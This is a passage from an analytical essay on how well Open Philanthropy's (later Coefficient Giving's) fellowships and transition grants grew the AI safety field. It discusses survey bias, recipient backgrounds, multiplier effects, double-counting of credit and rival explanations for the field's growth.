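In one question about financial support, Open Philanthropy asked respondents which of nine possible programs, including mentoring, summer schools and "scholarships/early financial support", would have been very useful to them personally. About 64% answered. The answers can show how many people wanted money, but not whether money changed the careers of those who got it. The scholarship option also covered independent workers and people starting projects, so those who chose it did not necessarily want funding for a degree.

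Asya Bergal and her team used a similar questionnaire in their 2023 survey, which they ran partly to evaluate their own grants. Only 4% of respondents named Open Philanthropy as a main influence, but its grants to individuals may have influenced more people than that, because someone whose master's degree the foundation paid for might well list the degree instead.

### When a funder surveys people it funds

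In the 2020 results, Open Philanthropy's rank as an influence depended heavily on how the question was asked. It came first or second among all the influences when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking, because its staff could see who had given each answer and because some respondents may have been crediting it for other organizations it funded.

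Respondents who hope for another grant have a reason to flatter the funder, but the gap could also have other causes. Rose suspected that people who are asked whether an organization helped them sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it. A list can also remind people of real help they had forgotten. When Rose checked 50 respondents in detail, about 20% had contradicted themselves by naming one influence as most important in the open question and then preferring a different one when they saw the list.

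Other organizations that survey their own users face the same difficulty. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as the most influential effective altruism resource for their careers, and 7% named the Centre for Effective Altruism. Personal contacts came first in *EA Survey 2020*, a survey of the wider movement by the research organization Rethink Priorities. In it, 38.7% of respondents cited personal contacts among the things with the largest effect on their ability to do good, and 37.1% cited the 80,000 Hours website. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so the gap between them doesn't measure bias, but it is a good reason to prefer a survey run by an outside organization.

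The choice of respondents probably affected the 2020 survey's results more than their politeness did. An anonymous form would have made the answers franker, but it would not have changed who was invited. Some of the advisors who recommended people for the survey worked at organizations on the list of 34. Rose also calls the data mainly "success stories", since people who began moving towards this work and then gave up were mostly not invited.

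### Whether different kinds of people came

The 2020 survey's respondents are also the nearest thing to a comparison group for the AI fellows, since most had not come through the fellowship. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes their education.

| | AI fellows | 2020 survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Doing or holding a doctorate | All, counting incoming students | 39% |
| Science, engineering or mathematics | Nearly all | 68% |
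| Studied at a leading university | At least 76% | 66% |

The last row counts the survey's 15 top-ranked universities plus Berkeley, which had the most fellows but was not among the 15. The 76% is a minimum because it counts only fellows who did their PhDs at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT or Oxford. The survey figure counts undergraduate as well as graduate study, which should make it higher.

The fellowship did not open the field to people from less famous universities. If anything, it drew on a narrower set of universities than the foundation's network did. It did reach many more machine learning researchers, most of whom had shown no particular interest in alignment. Open Philanthropy would have changed the makeup of the field if many of them had then moved into safety, but few of the fellows traced so far did.

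The transition grants look more likely than the fellowship to have widened the range of backgrounds in the field. The four recipients Coefficient Giving has featured publicly had trained in software; chemistry and mathematics; chemical engineering; and constitutional law. One runs an African research program. But Coefficient Giving chose whom to feature, perhaps partly for their variety, and it does not appear to have published the countries, universities or previous jobs of recipients as a group.

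Even complete figures on recipients would not show how the programs changed who entered the field. A program changes the field through the people who would not have entered without it, and they may be quite different from its typical recipient. Suppose 50 engineers and ten lawyers receive grants. The grant raises an engineer's chance of entering the field by five percentage points, because most would enter anyway, but raises a lawyer's by 40. On average, the program then adds 2.5 engineers and four lawyers, so most of the people it adds are lawyers even though most of its recipients are engineers.

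A funder could select recipients from 40 countries and still add nobody to the field from most of them, if those recipients would have entered it anyway. To learn whether the program broadened the field, an evaluator therefore has to estimate its effect separately for each kind of recipient. For a group as small as ten lawyers, gathering enough data would take many years of grants.

### Students, staff and organizations

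Recipients who teach or found organizations can affect far more people than the grant did directly. Asya Bergal calls this the multiplier effect. She thinks many of the people larger AI safety organizations are hiring would do more good by starting or joining organizations that bring others into the field.

Former AI fellows have had the chance to bring students into the field. Of the 12 whose careers are described in detail earlier, five hold faculty posts and a sixth was due to start one in 2025. No public source reports how many students they have supervised or how many of those students work on safety. Most of the six would probably have become professors without the fellowship, so it deserves credit for their students only if it changed what the professors work on.

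Former fellows co-founded three of the organizations in the 2025 analysis: FAR AI, with 15 people; the Center for AI Safety, with ten across its technical and other work; and Guide Labs, with four. Together they account for 29 of the field's roughly 1,100 people, or 2.6%. That is several times the number of fellows known to work mainly on safety. FAR AI also hosted an alignment workshop in New Orleans in 2023, so its influence reaches beyond its own staff.

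Even so, not all of those 29 people count as additions to the field. Suppose a founder's grant raised the chance that a 15-person organization would exist by ten percentage points, and that nine of its staff would otherwise have worked on AI safety somewhere else. The grant then added an expected 0.6 people, which is 10% of the other six. Even ten points may be too high for FAR AI, because Adam Gleave was already an experienced safety researcher when he co-founded it, in the same year that he became a fellow.

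When several programs are each credited with everyone an organization employs, their combined total counts the same people more than once. If one founder of a 15-person organization had a PhD fellowship, another had a transition grant, and the funder later supported the organization directly, the reports for all three programs could include the same 15 people, adding up to 45. Fellows can also be counted twice within a single program. Chris Maddison, from the 2018 class, co-supervised Dami Choi, whom Open Philanthropy chose in 2020. An evaluator who credits the 2018 class with Maddison's students and the 2020 class with its own members has counted Choi twice.

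Splitting the credit makes the totals add up. In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy split credit when a respondent named something with two sources. For example, it divided praise for 80,000 Hours' coaching equally between the organization and the coach. The same method would credit each of the three programs above with five people.

But a funder can't use equal shares to work out what it would lose by closing a program. Equal shares credit each of the three grants with five people, whereas closing one would lose all 15 if the organization needed all three to exist, and nobody if any one of them would have been enough. Shares are useful for checking that a set of programs isn't credited with more people than there are, but a decision about one program requires an estimate of what would happen without it.

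Recipients can also draw people into the wrong work. A commenter on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* thought 80,000 Hours was probably more responsible than any other organization for effective altruists working on AI capabilities. The commenter also mentioned people who had left very promising careers because somebody told them they could do more good in AI safety. No count of the AI safety field includes what they would have achieved in those careers.

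Open Philanthropy's team for growing the longtermist community wrote that its grantees mostly seemed to be bringing in promising people "at a good rate", and that it would therefore spend less time evaluating opportunities and more time creating them. This judgment covered its grantees in general, many of them organizations, so it is weak evidence that an individual with a six-month grant goes on to recruit others.

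### Other explanations for the growth

Large language models are the obvious rival explanation. They made AI risk much easier to take seriously, and they gave newcomers something to experiment on. The dates fit reasonably well. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found that technical work began to grow rapidly around 2020, the year of GPT-3, and that work on policy and advocacy accelerated around 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. More than half of the technical organizations it lists started between 2022 and 2024.

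Open Philanthropy's programs also began between 2018 and 2020, so the dates alone can't separate the two explanations. The size and type of the new employers are more informative. The UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American government's AI standards center all opened in 2023 or 2024, and in 2025 they employed about 135 people, or 12% of the field. Governments are very unlikely to have created them because of a few hundred grants to students and career changers.

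AI companies have also hired many more safety researchers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta employ 90 of the 600 technical people on the list, and commenters thought the true figure was higher. Alignment researchers such as Ethan Perez and Collin Burns could take these jobs, an option the class of 2018 mostly lacked. Hiring and training support each other, since companies need trained researchers to fill their safety teams, and students are more likely to learn the subject if it leads to a job.

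Technical AI safety staff grew by about 21% a year, while one commenter estimated 30–40% for people working on capabilities. If field-building had mattered a lot, one might expect safety to have grown faster than the rest of AI research. This comparison is crude, though, and safety might have fallen even further behind without field-building.

Training programs offer other routes into the field, but Open Philanthropy paid for many of them too. It lists MATS, BlueDot's courses and ML4Good's bootcamps among the programs it has funded. People also use several routes in turn. Alexandra Souly took a BlueDot course, then received a transition grant, and now mentors for MATS. MATS also includes *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which offers participants work as junior grantmakers, including helping to found new organizations.

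Coefficient Giving's staff have a strong reason to care which of these programs gets the credit for Souly, because they have to decide whether the next million dollars should go to 30 individuals or to a program that trains 30 people together. The answer makes little difference to someone judging Coefficient Giving as a whole.

### What individual grants still add

Newcomers have far more choices in 2026 than they did in 2018. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, for instance, takes researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company and was due to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work remotely or at Constellation, the Berkeley center that Bryce Cai visited as part of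 his transition grant.

For someone ready to do research, OpenAI's fellowship is probably better than a transition grant of the same length, because it comes with colleagues and a mentor, which a grant doesn't provide by default. But OpenAI selects for research ability and the capacity to carry out a project, asks for letters of reference, and expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset, in under five months. A physicist who has never trained a neural network would struggle to get in. A transition grant could pay for the months of study that would make her a plausible applicant.

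Individual grants also suit people whose plans don't fit a program's dates or subjects. A lawyer might need a master's degree, and a parent might be able to study only part-time. Someone who wants to criticize AI companies may prefer not to depend on one for income. These groups are much smaller than the pool of people who want to enter AI safety, and a grant program that focused on them would probably have a larger effect per recipient than one that also funded strong applicants to MATS.

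It is less clear whether the field can use more beginners. According to its EA Forum post, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about the people they needed, mostly in technical work. They reported many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. MATS presents this as their impressions, not a measurement. If they are right, a grant that helps a graduate become a junior researcher may mostly add to the number of people waiting for a place, while one that brings in an experienced manager or engineer could make room for several of them.

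AI itself may also reduce the value of beginners. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Asya Bergal's capacity-building essay guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Another replied that very little of the effect of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that the smartest newcomers will be using the models to improve their own work. If the first commenter is even partly right, five years of PhD funding is a much worse bet than it was in 2018, while a short grant to someone with experience that few others have loses less of its value.

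Small grants also compete for staff time. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving told job applicants to its AI teams that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year. That would fund 1,000 transition grants of $30,000 each, far more than one person could assess. The foundation said it was short of grantmakers, not money, and was shifting towards finding founders for specific projects it wanted to exist. It had closed one open call for proposals to make time for this.

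An individual grant can still be worth the staff time if its recipient becomes one of those founders. But the foundation now looks for founders directly and can fund a good one's whole organization. Transition grants are more useful for reaching people its staff would never think to contact, as an open call was in 2018. The foundation may be able to keep reaching them without using much of its own time by getting outside help with assessing applications, as it did from BlueDot in 2026.
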